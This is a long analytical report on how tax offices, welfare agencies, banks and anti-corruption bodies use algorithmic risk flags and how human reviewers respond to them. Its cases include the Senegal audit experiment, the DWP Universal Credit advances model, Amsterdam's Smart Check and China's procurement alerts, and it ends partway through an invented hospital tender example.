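The inspectors' spreadsheets marked the cases they had not selected as "New methods". In the 2022 results, inspectors were four percentage points less likely to start an audit if the formula had selected it, and the gap was wider for full audits. They also preferred to start audits of larger firms, but this did not explain the gap, which remained for firms of almost every size. In a 2024 seminar abstract, Brockmeyer also reported that observable differences between the firms could not explain the gap.

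*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, the full paper by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), reports a gap of 17 percentage points in its current abstract, but the earlier figure of four points pooled both kinds of audit. According to *Intelligent taxation and AI*, a blog post by the International Growth Centre, a research organisation that works with governments, the gap in the full paper is for full audits, where the reluctance was always stronger.

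Inspectors may have had good reasons for their reluctance, such as knowing that a firm had closed or that its strange-looking accounts were normal for the trade. They may also have had selfish ones. In the registration, the financial yield of an audit includes the inspector's bonus, so a small firm picked by a formula may have looked like a poor use of a month. The experiment did not change anyone's pay or career prospects.

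### How much evasion the formula found

The published results have changed several times. In 2022 the researchers found no significant difference between the amounts inspectors demanded in audits chosen by the formula and in audits chosen by inspectors, and Brockmeyer still described the amounts as similar in a 2024 abstract. In September 2025, Bachas and colleagues reported that audits chosen by the formula detected 89% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors, a figure that is now 47%.

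The 47% figure corrects the earlier 89%. Both appear in abstracts of the same World Bank paper, but 47% is also in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), which the World Bank added to its catalogue in January 2026. A version that Bachas and colleagues issued through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, still has 89% in its abstract, so readers will probably keep seeing both figures.

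The reason for the correction is less clear. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), working for the World Bank, ran the researchers' code on the original data and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. They reviewed a third submission, so the researchers may have found a mistake while preparing the files, but the review does not mention the correction. The review also covered only the calculations, so it cannot show whether the tax office recorded its audits correctly.

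The earlier change, from "similar" to "much less", is easier to explain. The 2022 results relied on partial records of audit outcomes, which the researchers already planned to replace with manually digitised records they considered more complete.

A lower total does not necessarily mean that the formula chose badly, because an audit that never takes place detects nothing. Suppose inspectors carried out 70 of every 100 audits they had chosen and 53 of every 100 chosen by the formula. Even if each completed audit uncovered the same amount, the formula's total would be 24% lower. If the 47% shortfall covers all planned audits, each completed audit chosen by the formula would have to uncover about 30% less than one chosen by inspectors to account for the rest. The exact contribution of each factor depends on how many audits the inspectors carried out, but on any plausible figure their reluctance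 would explain part of the shortfall.

Even the remaining part may reflect how hard inspectors looked as well as which firms were chosen. Inspectors knew which cases were their own and may have examined those more closely, so a firm could have yielded less just because the formula had picked it. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when an office introduces such a formula and changes nothing else, but weaker evidence of whether the formula or the inspector is better at spotting evasion.

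The 2022 results suggest that the formula's success depended heavily on its data. The audits it selected were more likely than the inspectors' own to uncover evasion among the roughly 28% of taxpayers with records from customs, the treasury or other third parties, but less likely among the rest. This fits the difference between the two kinds of warning sign. An inspector has two documents to compare if customs recorded more imports than a firm could have sold, but if the firm has a low profit margin, the inspector knows only that the margin is unusual and has to think of a reason.

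According to *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a more complex machine learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The formula did not reduce corruption either, although taking the choice of firms away from inspectors might have been expected to stop them from sparing their friends. The Senegalese formula was about as readable as such a system can be, but the inspectors still preferred their own cases, which suggests that a readable model is not enough to win over its users.

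### Giving inspectors the reasons

The desk audits included a direct test of giving inspectors reasons. The researchers randomly varied the extra information that came with each case, however the case had been selected. According to the registration, inspectors received nothing extra for some cases, the three most important risk indicators for others, and for the rest, the indicators and a spreadsheet of the firm's declarations and outside records for the last four years. The researchers could provide indicators even for firms that inspectors had chosen, because the formula scores every firm.

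In the 2022 results, the information made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not significantly improve what the audit yielded. One plausible explanation is that the information saved them from having to assemble the file. An inspector who receives a list of imports next to the declared sales can begin at once. But if the indicators are no better than the inspector's own idea of where to look, the audit will yield about as much as it would have without them.

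The 2022 analysis measured yield only for audits that inspectors had started, so a real benefit of the information might not show up in the results. Suppose that, without information, inspectors start the 50 most promising of 100 cases and find evasion in 25. With information, they start ten more, less promising cases and find evasion in three of them. Their success rate falls from 50% to 47%, although they have caught three more evaders.

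The inspectors who received nothing extra had also seen the general list of indicators, so the experiment compared a little explanation with more. It did not test a system that keeps its whole method secret. Every full audit chosen by the formula came with its three main flags, so those audits cannot be used to compare cases with reasons to cases without them.

Bachas and colleagues called their 2022 results preliminary, and the information test does not appear in the later abstracts. The main result changed so much when the data improved that the information test result may have changed too. The finding that reasons can get a case opened is therefore tentative for now, but it has some value for an office where many flagged cases are never opened.

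### Advice that officials already agreed with

Officials seem to accept advice most readily when it matches their own opinion. In *Just Like I Thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations matched the officers' professional intuition and others contradicted it, and some came with an explanation. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and the explanations had no effect on their trust.

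This is reassuring for anyone worried that police officers will follow any computer recommendation, but less so for anyone hoping that software will correct their mistakes. Advice can correct officials only when they disagree with it, and that was when the officers were least inclined to follow it. The recommendations were about policing, not fraud, and the officers' answers had no consequences for anyone.

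Explanations can also make disagreement worse. In a field experiment at a public employment service, Shapley attributions led counsellors to worse decisions when the display included a feature that conflicted with their beliefs. A fraud office could easily have the same problem. Suppose a caseworker believes that long-standing claimants are honest, and the screen lists "claiming for nine years" as a factor that raised the score. The caseworker may decide that the system is unreliable and dismiss a flag that rested mainly on an undeclared wage. Without the list, they might have checked the payroll.

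The list gives the caseworker grounds to doubt one factor, and the danger is that they will reject the others too. That would not be a reason to hide the doubted factor, because the caseworker may be right about it.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) used decisions about teachers' contracts to test whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which they call *selective adherence*. They also tested for automation bias by giving some participants a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent prediction from a human expert. Both groups also saw warning signs that the prediction might be wrong.

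Their first experiment, with 605 people in the Netherlands, found no sign that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. A second, with 904 people, found the same. But participants in the second experiment were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place soon after a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud, so the civil servants may have been unusually careful or aware of which answers would be considered good.

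These experiments compared deference to a computer with deference to a human expert, and people can defer too much to both. The results therefore do not show that automation bias is rare. For example, an official who accepts 90% of wrong advice from either source shows no particular bias toward computers but still needs supervision.

Selective adherence would be especially hard to notice in fraud work. For example, two benefit claimants might have the same unexplained score of 0.87. The caseworker might ask one for a missing payslip and refer the other, who has a foreign surname, for investigation. Both decisions would look reasonable in the file, the first as the caseworker's own judgement and the second as following the system. The unequal treatment would only appear when someone compared many files.

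### Unexplained scores in child protection

The closest evidence on how an unexplained score affects daily work comes from child protection in the United States, where teams decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 families in which teams made some decisions with an algorithm's risk score and others without it.

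Giving workers the score reduced the number of children who later went to hospital with injuries. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score helped them concentrate on other important features of the allegation. This is a better result than any of the explanation experiments produced. The outcome is also unusually convincing, because hospital staff record injuries without knowing the score.

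An important difference from fraud detection is that the child protection cases all began with a report from somebody who was worried about a child, so the teams already had an allegation to discuss even though the score came without reasons. A benefits office whose only ground for suspicion is the score has no such allegation. The purposes also differ, because a child may need help even if nobody has done anything wrong, whereas a fraud inquiry is meant to establish whether somebody has.

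The trial supports a modest use of unexplained scores. A team with a detailed file can use the score to help decide how much attention the file deserves. The retailer's analysts used their scores in a similar way, with the transaction data on the same screen.

### Whether officials defer too much

On this evidence, officials follow advice selectively, rather than consistently relying on it too much or too little. The Senegalese inspectors avoided cases that a formula had chosen, and the Dutch police officers followed the advice they already agreed with. Whether this selectivity is good depends on how well officials choose which advice to reject. Only the Senegalese evidence comes from tax enforcement, and none of the evidence comes from benefit fraud.

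In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions by American judges who could overrule a risk algorithm. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The study was not a randomised trial, and the researchers had to allow for being unable to observe how jailed defendants would have behaved on release. Still, the result is hard to read as support for human judgement in general.

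The Senegalese inspectors seem to have judged better, at least on the amounts they found, perhaps because their task was different. An inspector who has worked in one district for years may know which firms keep two sets of books, and the formula had no outside records on most of them. A bail judge, by contrast, has a short hearing and little information that the algorithm lacks.

Some algorithms replace an official's judgement instead of advising on it. *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026) compared officials' property tax valuations with an algorithm's in 94 neighbourhoods of Dakar, Senegal, containing more than 41,600 properties. A random draw determined which method each neighbourhood used. The algorithm set the valuation directly, so its effect did not depend on an inspector deciding to open a file.

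The International Growth Centre describes an Indian state where machine learning could accurately identify "ghost firms", which exist only to sell false invoices, but did not necessarily improve enforcement. Inspectors lacked the time and resources to follow up, and the models had learned from proxies that did not always correspond to violations the law could punish. Even when a flag was accurate, the office could not always prove a violation.

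In Paraguay, by contrast, a customs algorithm directs inspectors to a smaller number of shipments. Early results suggest that inspectors find fraud in 73% of the shipments they inspect, up from 18%, while full inspections fall by about 70%. Where they once made 100 inspections and found 18 frauds, they would now make about 30 and find about 22. An inspector who trusted these flags would usually be right, but one who trusted the flags in the earlier benefits example, where 14% were correct, would usually be wrong. Inspectors would need information beyond the flag itself to tell the two situations apart.

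An office could check whether its officials reject the right flags by following up a random sample of the rejected ones. It could also give each inspector a mix of cases chosen by colleagues and by the software, without marking which are which. The Senegalese inspectors knew which cases the software had chosen, so nobody can tell how thoroughly they would have examined those cases without knowing.

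## How agencies and banks review flags

Unlike the Senegalese tax office, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tries to keep its reviewers from knowing which cases the software has chosen. According to *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the legal campaign group Foxglove, caseworkers do not see the risk score and receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. Foxglove learned this during a three-year inquiry with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People.

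### Reviewing without the score

DWP has published most about the model that screens requests for Universal Credit advances. An advance is a repayable sum for people who are waiting for their first benefit payment. DWP used to require everyone who wanted one to attend an appointment. Now the model, trained on the outcomes of earlier requests, estimates how likely each new request is to be fraudulent and refers the riskiest to a caseworker. The caseworker approves or declines the request before any money is paid. DWP's official record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, confirms that the caseworker gets no risk rating and is not told that a model made the referral. Some referrals are control cases, chosen at random from requests that the model rated low risk.

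Hiding the score from caseworkers keeps them from deferring to it. Without the control cases, however, the referral itself would be a warning, because every request in the queue would be there on suspicion. How well the control cases prevent this depends on their share of referrals, which the record doesn't give. If only one referral in fifty were a control case, caseworkers could still safely assume that the request in front of them had looked suspicious.

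Hiding the score also makes the results more informative. DWP counts a referral as correct if the caseworker declines the advance. Caseworkers who could see the scores might decline more requests because they scored high, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The control cases give DWP an estimate of how much fraud the model misses.

The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that in 2024-25 caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among requests the model had marked as high risk as in a random sample. DWP writes that this sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, the fraud rate among high-risk requests could be at most twice the sample's rate, so DWP probably takes the same percentage of each group or adjusts the results afterwards.

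Nobody can work out from the figure of 2.9 alone how many flags are wrong. If caseworkers decline 1% of a random sample, they decline about 3% of the flagged requests and clear the other 97%. If they decline 10% of the sample, they decline 29% of the flagged requests. DWP can calculate the precision from its own records, but its assessment gives neither decline rate. The measure also relies on caseworkers being right. A flagged thief with convincing documents counts as a false positive, and an honest applicant who can't prove an address may count as a fraudster.

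The disadvantage of this arrangement is that the caseworker doesn't know what to investigate. Suppose the model flags a request because the same bank account has appeared on three others. The caseworker sees only an ordinary request and has to think of checking the account. DWP expects caseworkers to review all available and relevant information, but the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP's computer systems don't let staff see everything the department holds about a claimant. A caseworker could approve a fraudulent request because the record that would reveal the fraud is in a system they can't see.

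### Who has to go through a review

Foxglove concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review. That is probably right for the individual decision, but the advances model still determines who faces a review in the first place. DWP compared groups of applicants in two ways, by how likely the model was to refer them and by how likely a referral was to be correct:

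| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

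People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely as the middle group to face a referral, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, so that figure is unreliable.

If the model referred 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers declined 20 of those and cleared 80, the ratios imply that it would refer 280 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65. Caseworkers would decline about 32 of those and clear 248. Honest older applicants would therefore face about three times as many pointless reviews as honest younger ones.

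The National Audit Office says that both older claimants and non-UK nationals are over-referred, and DWP has promised to retrain the model. The case is clearer for older claimants, because referrals of people over 45 are less often correct. Referrals of non-UK nationals are correct about as often as those of UK nationals, as one might expect if the model applied the same standard to both. But honest non-UK nationals still face a review more than twice as often as honest UK nationals. If the groups differ in how often their requests are fraudulent, a model generally can't make its flags equally reliable for both groups and also flag honest people in each equally often. DWP would have to decide which matters more, and it can't decide that just by retraining the model.

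Leaving nationality out of the model doesn't remove the difference between UK and non-UK nationals. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined confidential information from DWP and was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). The difference presumably comes from other facts that are more common among non-UK nationals, such as a short record in British databases.

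Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law that DWP could test, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions about the others. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) quotes Amnesty International's warning to MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. DWP could collect more answers by surveying a sample of the people it refers.

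The harm to an honest applicant also depends on what happens during the review. When a caseworker approves an advance that the model has flagged, the median delay is one day, which is short but still matters to someone with no money for food. Other DWP reviews have been much harder on claimants. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) pieced together DWP's methods from 51 freedom of information requests, seven of which the department had fully answered. They describe a Risk Review Team that uses data matching to check claims already being paid. The MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about 29 constituents whose benefits DWP had suspended while the team reviewed their claims. In 2022 she asked for the total number of suspensions, which was 177,638. DWP had reinstated 7,221 of those claims. These figures don't show how many of the other claimants had committed fraud and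 how many had failed to reply.

### What the reviews save

The National Audit Office puts the savings from the advances model at £4.4 million since May 2022. According to Trendall, DWP's most senior official told MPs that over three years caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model. That is a saving of about £630 per rejected request, roughly the size of an ordinary advance. DWP says its other controls have prevented far more fraud. It also credits the model with helping to more than halve the estimated amount of fraud in advances, but on these figures the model's direct share must be small.

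DWP has not disclosed the model's cost, so outsiders can't tell whether it pays for itself. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* mentions about £70 million over three years for advanced analytics, but that covers much more than this model. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which MPs published in September 2026, gives a later assessment of the model's effectiveness, so the 2024-25 results may be out of date.

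A much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, examines Universal Credit claims already in payment. It began with seven staff in February 2022 and had 3,100 by April 2024. A contractor had added about 2,600 more by January 2025. Its estimated savings of £581 million come to about £505 for each of the 1.15 million reviews.

The software may not be choosing claims well. Staff found mistakes in 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office, although DWP had expected 24%. DWP's random sample for its annual statistics also found mistakes in 24%, but DWP fairly objects that this sample counts any mistake of 10p or more, while Targeted Case Review looks for larger ones. DWP could test whether targeting works better than random selection by putting some randomly chosen claims through the same review, as it already does with advances.

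Following up flags is a large part of the cost of using them. *Government use of data analytics* (2026), published by the Public Accounts Committee, records a hearing at which Mark Cheeseman, head of Britain's Public Sector Fraud Authority, described the costs of the National Fraud Initiative, which compares records from many public bodies. Taking part costs £1,265, but each body must also prepare its data and pay staff to separate real problems from false positives. The committee's chair said the Department for Work and Pensions had withdrawn two fraud detection systems, at least one of which could disadvantage certain groups, but Cheeseman could not discuss them.

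The National Audit Office's July 2025 report on data analytics found that departments have not always employed enough staff to get the best return from their software. It recommends that they adjust the number of reviewers and the software together, and use what staff learn to reduce both missed fraud and false positives. Private companies reduce the number of reviews by approving low-risk transactions automatically. A benefits office could do the same, but it would need to hold back a random sample for review to find out how much fraud it was approving.

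### A bank's money-laundering alert

Two British banks showed the National Audit Office how they screen payments for fraud. Banks may stop a payment if the account name doesn't match, or if mouse movements suggest that someone has taken over the customer's account. With a money-laundering alert, by contrast, the bank usually hasn't lost anything and has to decide whether to report its own customer to the authorities.

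The *BSA/AML Examination Manual* of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which American examiners use to inspect banks, describes the process. Suppose a café that normally receives card payments deposits just under $10,000 in cash nine times in two weeks. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so someone may be splitting a larger sum to avoid a report. The bank's software raises an alert.

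An analyst compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the café. If the café ran a festival stall that month, the analyst may close the alert. Otherwise the analyst escalates it to an investigator, who looks at related accounts and public records and may ask the branch who brought in the cash. This saves investigators time, but an analyst in a hurry can close an alert before anyone more experienced has seen it.

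A designated employee or committee then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. The bank needs only a reason to suspect a crime, not proof of one, and it generally has 30 days to file once it knows enough to justify a report. An alert alone doesn't start the 30-day period. Otherwise banks would have to treat every software warning as a suspicion before anyone had looked at it.

The report includes a written narrative, which 2003 guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives these reports, says should cover who, what, when, where and why, and how the scheme worked. For the café, an investigator would give the dates and amounts, name the person who made the deposits, and explain why festival sales or seasonal trade can't account for them. "The system gave this customer a score of 0.87" would not explain why the deposits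 were suspicious. Someone at the bank therefore has to supply a chain of reasoning before the report is filed, even if the software supplied none. But the bank does this work only after it has decided to report, and most alerts don't lead to a report.

Banks have much less need to explain why they closed an alert. The manual advised them to document decisions not to file, but in October 2025 FinCEN and the federal bank supervisors stated that no rule requires this, and that a short statement is usually enough if a bank chooses to write one. This saves work on the most common outcome, closing an alert without filing, but makes the records less useful to an auditor.

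Quality checks can catch some careless reviews. A bank may have a second employee re-examine a sample of closed alerts, and independent testers must examine its anti-money-laundering programme. Some banks also review activity just below the alert threshold to see whether they have set the threshold too high. The manual warns banks not to set the volume of alerts solely by the number of staff available. The *PixSim* simulator sets it this way, and a bank with a long queue has an incentive to do the same.

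Figures on false positives are poor. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published a survey of 19 banks. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. The share of alerts that were false can't be calculated from these figures, because one report can cover several alerts, a closed alert may concern a crime that nobody recognised, and a report isn't proof of a crime. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

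The survey is old, and the banks behind it wanted lighter rules. But official American statistics can't replace the survey, because they count the reports that banks file, not the alerts they close. Newer figures tend to come from companies that sell monitoring software. Sharma, for example, cites an estimate from one such company, Nasdaq Verafin, that false positives take up about 27% of the working time of anti-financial-crime teams.

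### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare model, Smart Check, that was readable and fair from the start. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Caseworkers already decided which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped the model would lead to fewer investigations and find more of the applications with real problems.

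Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, which learns a separate curve for each characteristic and adds up the values to get a score. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. Because the score is a sum, the model can list the characteristics that raised it. A caseworker could learn, for example, that having four addresses on file raised an applicant's score the most. The caseworker could then look into those addresses, although moving often is not in itself fraud.

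Before using the model on new applications, the city tested it for bias and found that it wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. Rotterdam's welfare model had shown the same problem. The developers reduced the difference by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less, but they did not declare the model fair on that basis.

In 2023, the city piloted Smart Check on real applications and compared it with its caseworkers. The bias returned in a different form, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones who needed investigation. The city ended the project because it had achieved neither of its aims.

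Amsterdam's model was interpretable, but that did not prevent the problems in the pilot. The developers could read every curve but could not predict who would apply during the pilot or how the model's weights would affect those applicants. Comparing the model with caseworkers was more useful, because it showed that the city would gain nothing from the model even without the bias. DWP's figure of 2.9 compares its model with random selection, an easier test than comparing it with experienced staff. When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it was left with its old screening by caseworkers, who may also be biased.

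### The practices compared

Offices have other ways to improve reviews besides changing the model. Some have been through a test with real reviewers, but others rest mainly on guidance and common sense:

| Practice | Problem it addresses | Cost | Evaluated or only prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | Reviewers may defer to the number | No lead, and probably slower reviews | Evaluated in a small experiment: the retailer's analysts took longer without the score, with similar losses. DWP has published no such comparison. |
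| Reason codes | Reviewers don't know where to start | May raise confidence without improving decisions | Evaluated as lists of features: no clear gain in accuracy for fraud analysts, but Senegalese inspectors started more audits |
| Random control cases | Nobody knows what the model misses | Staff time, and reviews of people nobody suspects | DWP uses them to evaluate its model, but has not published a test of their effect on caseworkers |
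| Second reviewer | One person's mistake goes unnoticed | More staff time and longer delays | Only prescribed |
| Recorded reasons for clearing | Auditors can't tell what the reviewer checked | A few minutes on each of a great many cases | Only prescribed, and no longer expected of American banks |
| Feedback to the model | The same false positives keep returning | Reviewers' mistakes become training data | Only prescribed |

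An office can withhold the score and still give a reason by passing on a fact, such as "this bank account appears on three other requests". The control cases make this harder, because if only flagged requests arrived with such a fact, caseworkers would soon recognise the others as controls.

The office could avoid this problem by attaching the most unusual facts to every case, flagged or not. The researchers in Senegal did something similar when they gave inspectors risk indicators for firms the inspectors had chosen themselves. Caseworkers would then have somewhere to start without knowing whether those facts had influenced the software's result. DWP already mixes flagged and random requests, so it could easily test the idea by attaching facts to half of them and comparing how much fraud caseworkers find, and how many honest applicants they turn away, with and without the facts.

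## Corruption flags on officials and public contracts

An official who takes bribes may be the boss of the person reviewing the flag, or may control the records the reviewer needs, whereas a benefit claimant has no influence over the caseworker. Corruption is also harder to flag than payment fraud because few cases come to light and most steps in a corrupt deal look lawful.

### Why corruption is harder to flag

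Bribery seldom produces a complaint, because both sides gain from it. This leaves models with fewer labelled cases to learn from than in card fraud, where customers report strange payments to their bank. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026), a paper on contracts in Ecuador, says that researchers have made little use of machine learning against corruption largely because they lack big, reliable sets of labelled cases. In *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, Resimić (2025) writes that training a model only on the few known cases reinforces investigators' blind spots.

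Positive-unlabelled learning is a partial remedy. It treats confirmed cases as corrupt and all others as unknown rather than clean. The simplest version estimates the chance that a tender is corrupt by dividing the chance that it becomes a confirmed case by the share of corrupt tenders that investigators confirm. If they confirm one in five corrupt tenders, a tender with a 4% chance of becoming a confirmed case has a 20% chance of being corrupt. *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning* (2021) applies this method to auctions with only one bid.

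The simple formula works only if investigators are equally likely to catch every kind of corruption. It underestimates the risk of schemes that they are more likely to miss. Suppose they confirm only one in twenty of the most skilful schemes. A tender with a true 20% chance of hiding such a scheme then has a 1% chance of becoming a confirmed case, and dividing that by one-fifth gives an estimate of 5%.

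Even a complete file may contain nothing illegal. Wang Conghu, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who has studied public procurement for more than twenty years, was interviewed by Phoenix (凤凰网) for *AI抓贪官,找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026). He compares a rigged tender to a search for a spouse in which the requirements on height, weight, house and car describe someone the searcher has already chosen. Anyone may apply, and each requirement can be defended by itself. The bribe may arrive three or five years later, or go to a relative as a share in the business. In one case Phoenix cites, a county official's nephew pretended to invest 760,000 yuan in a project, soon got the money back, and still collected 2 million yuan as his "profit". In another, the head of a city investment company had businessmen keep his bribes for him until he retired, so a search of his bank account on the day of the tender would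 have found nothing.

Cowhig (2026), in *2026: AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption, Oversight Expansion and Improving Government Efficiency*, writes that the effect of such systems in China always depends on who controls the data and who sets the criteria for abnormal behaviour. An official with that power could leave one department's contracts out of the data, or set a threshold just above a friend's usual prices.

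### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies developed an AI system called Zero Trust to monitor officials at work and in private life. Chen (2019) described it in the South China Morning Post article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The system could cross-reference more than 150 protected central and local government databases. It mapped officials' relationships and looked for events such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a public contract in the name of an official, a relative or a friend. It calculated how likely the event was to be corrupt and alerted the authorities if the result exceeded a set level.

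A researcher on the project told Chen that the AI could quickly point out a corrupt official but was "not very good at explaining the process" behind its conclusion. The researcher said it was right in most cases, but a person had to work closely with it. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, Hunan province, said his office used the AI's results only as a reference and had to verify them, and that people always made the final decision.

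Checking an unexplained alert about an official could be very intrusive. If the reviewer knew that a bid by the official's brother had triggered the alert, they could read that one tender file. Without a reason, they would have to go through the savings, cars, houses and friends of a whole family, and an innocent official would face a much wider search than the suspicion justified.

According to Chen, Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 for misconduct such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The article doesn't say how many alerts were wrong, so nobody can calculate the system's precision from it, and the claim that the system was "right in most cases" is one researcher's impression.

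The total of 8,721 is also surprisingly high for an experiment in 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. The authorities had disciplined more than 1.4 million people across China since 2012, so an even share for 1% of the country would be about 14,000, and the total is over 60% of that. Either Zero Trust had taken over most of the discipline work in these places, or the count includes many cases in which it played a small part. The article's summary says the system "helped snare" these officials, which would fit the second explanation.

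All of this comes from one newspaper article, and most of the people it quotes are anonymous. Futurism's *Did it work too well?* repeats the Post's quotations, so it adds no confirmation. The article is more credible because Zhang spoke under his own name and the researchers admitted a weakness in their own product, which they would be less likely to do if they were inventing a success story.

The reasons for the system's decline are even less certain. Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan, had stopped using it by the time Chen wrote. The researchers said officials resisted being watched, and there is some support for this. The team had deliberately started in poor and remote places to avoid provoking powerful officials, and a discipline official in Xiushui county said that nobody had been willing to hand over data without "a bit of pressure". But researchers who are losing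 a project have an obvious motive to say that it worked too well, and none of the local authorities answered Chen's questions. Some officials also objected, fairly, whatever their motives, that no law or regulation authorised a computer to search sensitive databases.

Nobody in the article says that missing explanations led to the shutdowns, but the lack of them can't have helped. Any official, corrupt or honest, could truthfully complain that the system flagged them without a specific accusation.

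### An odd score in Jiangshan

A later Chinese case began with a much more specific alert. Software flagged possible misconduct in several tenders, and in January 2025 discipline officials in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, a manager of state assets in the city of Jiangshan, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. In November a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

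*AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* (Lü 吕, 2026) describes how the inquiry started. Years earlier, 26 companies had bid for a contract to light the city's streets and buildings. The discipline commission ran the old file through its monitoring system and found that the winner's qualifications and technical record were unremarkable, but the experts' marks for them were far above average. The system issued warnings of "unfair experts" and "bid-rigging". Investigators looked into the marks and found that the winning firm's owner had used Feng to approach the person in charge of the tender, and had paid 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). They then rechecked other projects that Feng had worked on. Phoenix reports that in one from 2020, he had written the specifications around one company's product and taken more than 200,000 yuan.

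The mismatch between the firm's high marks and its record gave the investigators a question to put to the experts. An honest expert might have had a good answer, which the investigators could have compared with the bid. High marks alone would have been useless as a warning, because a winner nearly always has them.

The Party's discipline commission published the case as an example of what technology can do, and state television included it in a documentary series. The case proves that such an alert can lead investigators to a real bribe, but not how many other odd scores the system flagged in Jiangshan or how many of those had innocent explanations. Innocent explanations matter more as authorities reopen old contracts in bulk, because an expert who marked a bid generously but honestly in 2019 may no longer remember why. Shanghai's platform has re-examined 12,000 past projects since its trial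 began in May 2026, according to Lü.

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and seven other agencies issued guidelines on AI in public bidding in February 2026, on the 10th according to Trivium China's *China to reform government procurement with AI* (2026). The Standard reports that the systems are to "dig for clues to suspected bid-rigging" and supply a reference for disciplinary and law enforcement authorities. An output is therefore a lead, much as Zhang described it in 2019. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that the agencies want some provinces and cities to use AI in the main stages of bidding, including detecting collusion, before 2027 begins, and the rest of the country to follow within another year.

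Wang told Phoenix that an alert about collusion must include the reason for it, such as abnormal prices or shared staff and shareholders, so that officials can verify it. Lü likewise argues that investigators may prejudge a case if they treat an alert as fact, so the system should keep a clear record of its reasoning, including the data it used.

Treating alerts as leads protects innocent officials from being convicted on a software alert alone. It also makes it easy for an office to protect a guilty ally by dropping the lead without telling anybody. Outsiders could detect this only if the office had to record every alert, who closed it and why.

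### One tender and four indicators

Procurement auditors can also find suspicious contracts by looking for known warning signs, or red flags. *Validating corruption risk measures* (2023) explains that the aim of corruption in procurement is to steer contracts secretly and repeatedly to a preferred bidder. To do this, the buyer has to keep competitors out or make sure they lose, and both leave traces in the tender file.

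In an invented example, a hospital wants six ultrasound scanners and has a budget of €900,000. It receives bids of €880,000 and €897,000 and accepts the lower one. An auditor's software raises four flags:

| Indicator | What the file shows | Possible innocent explanation | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short deadline | Firms had eight days to bid, and the hospital usually allows thirty | The old scanners had broken down | Repair records |
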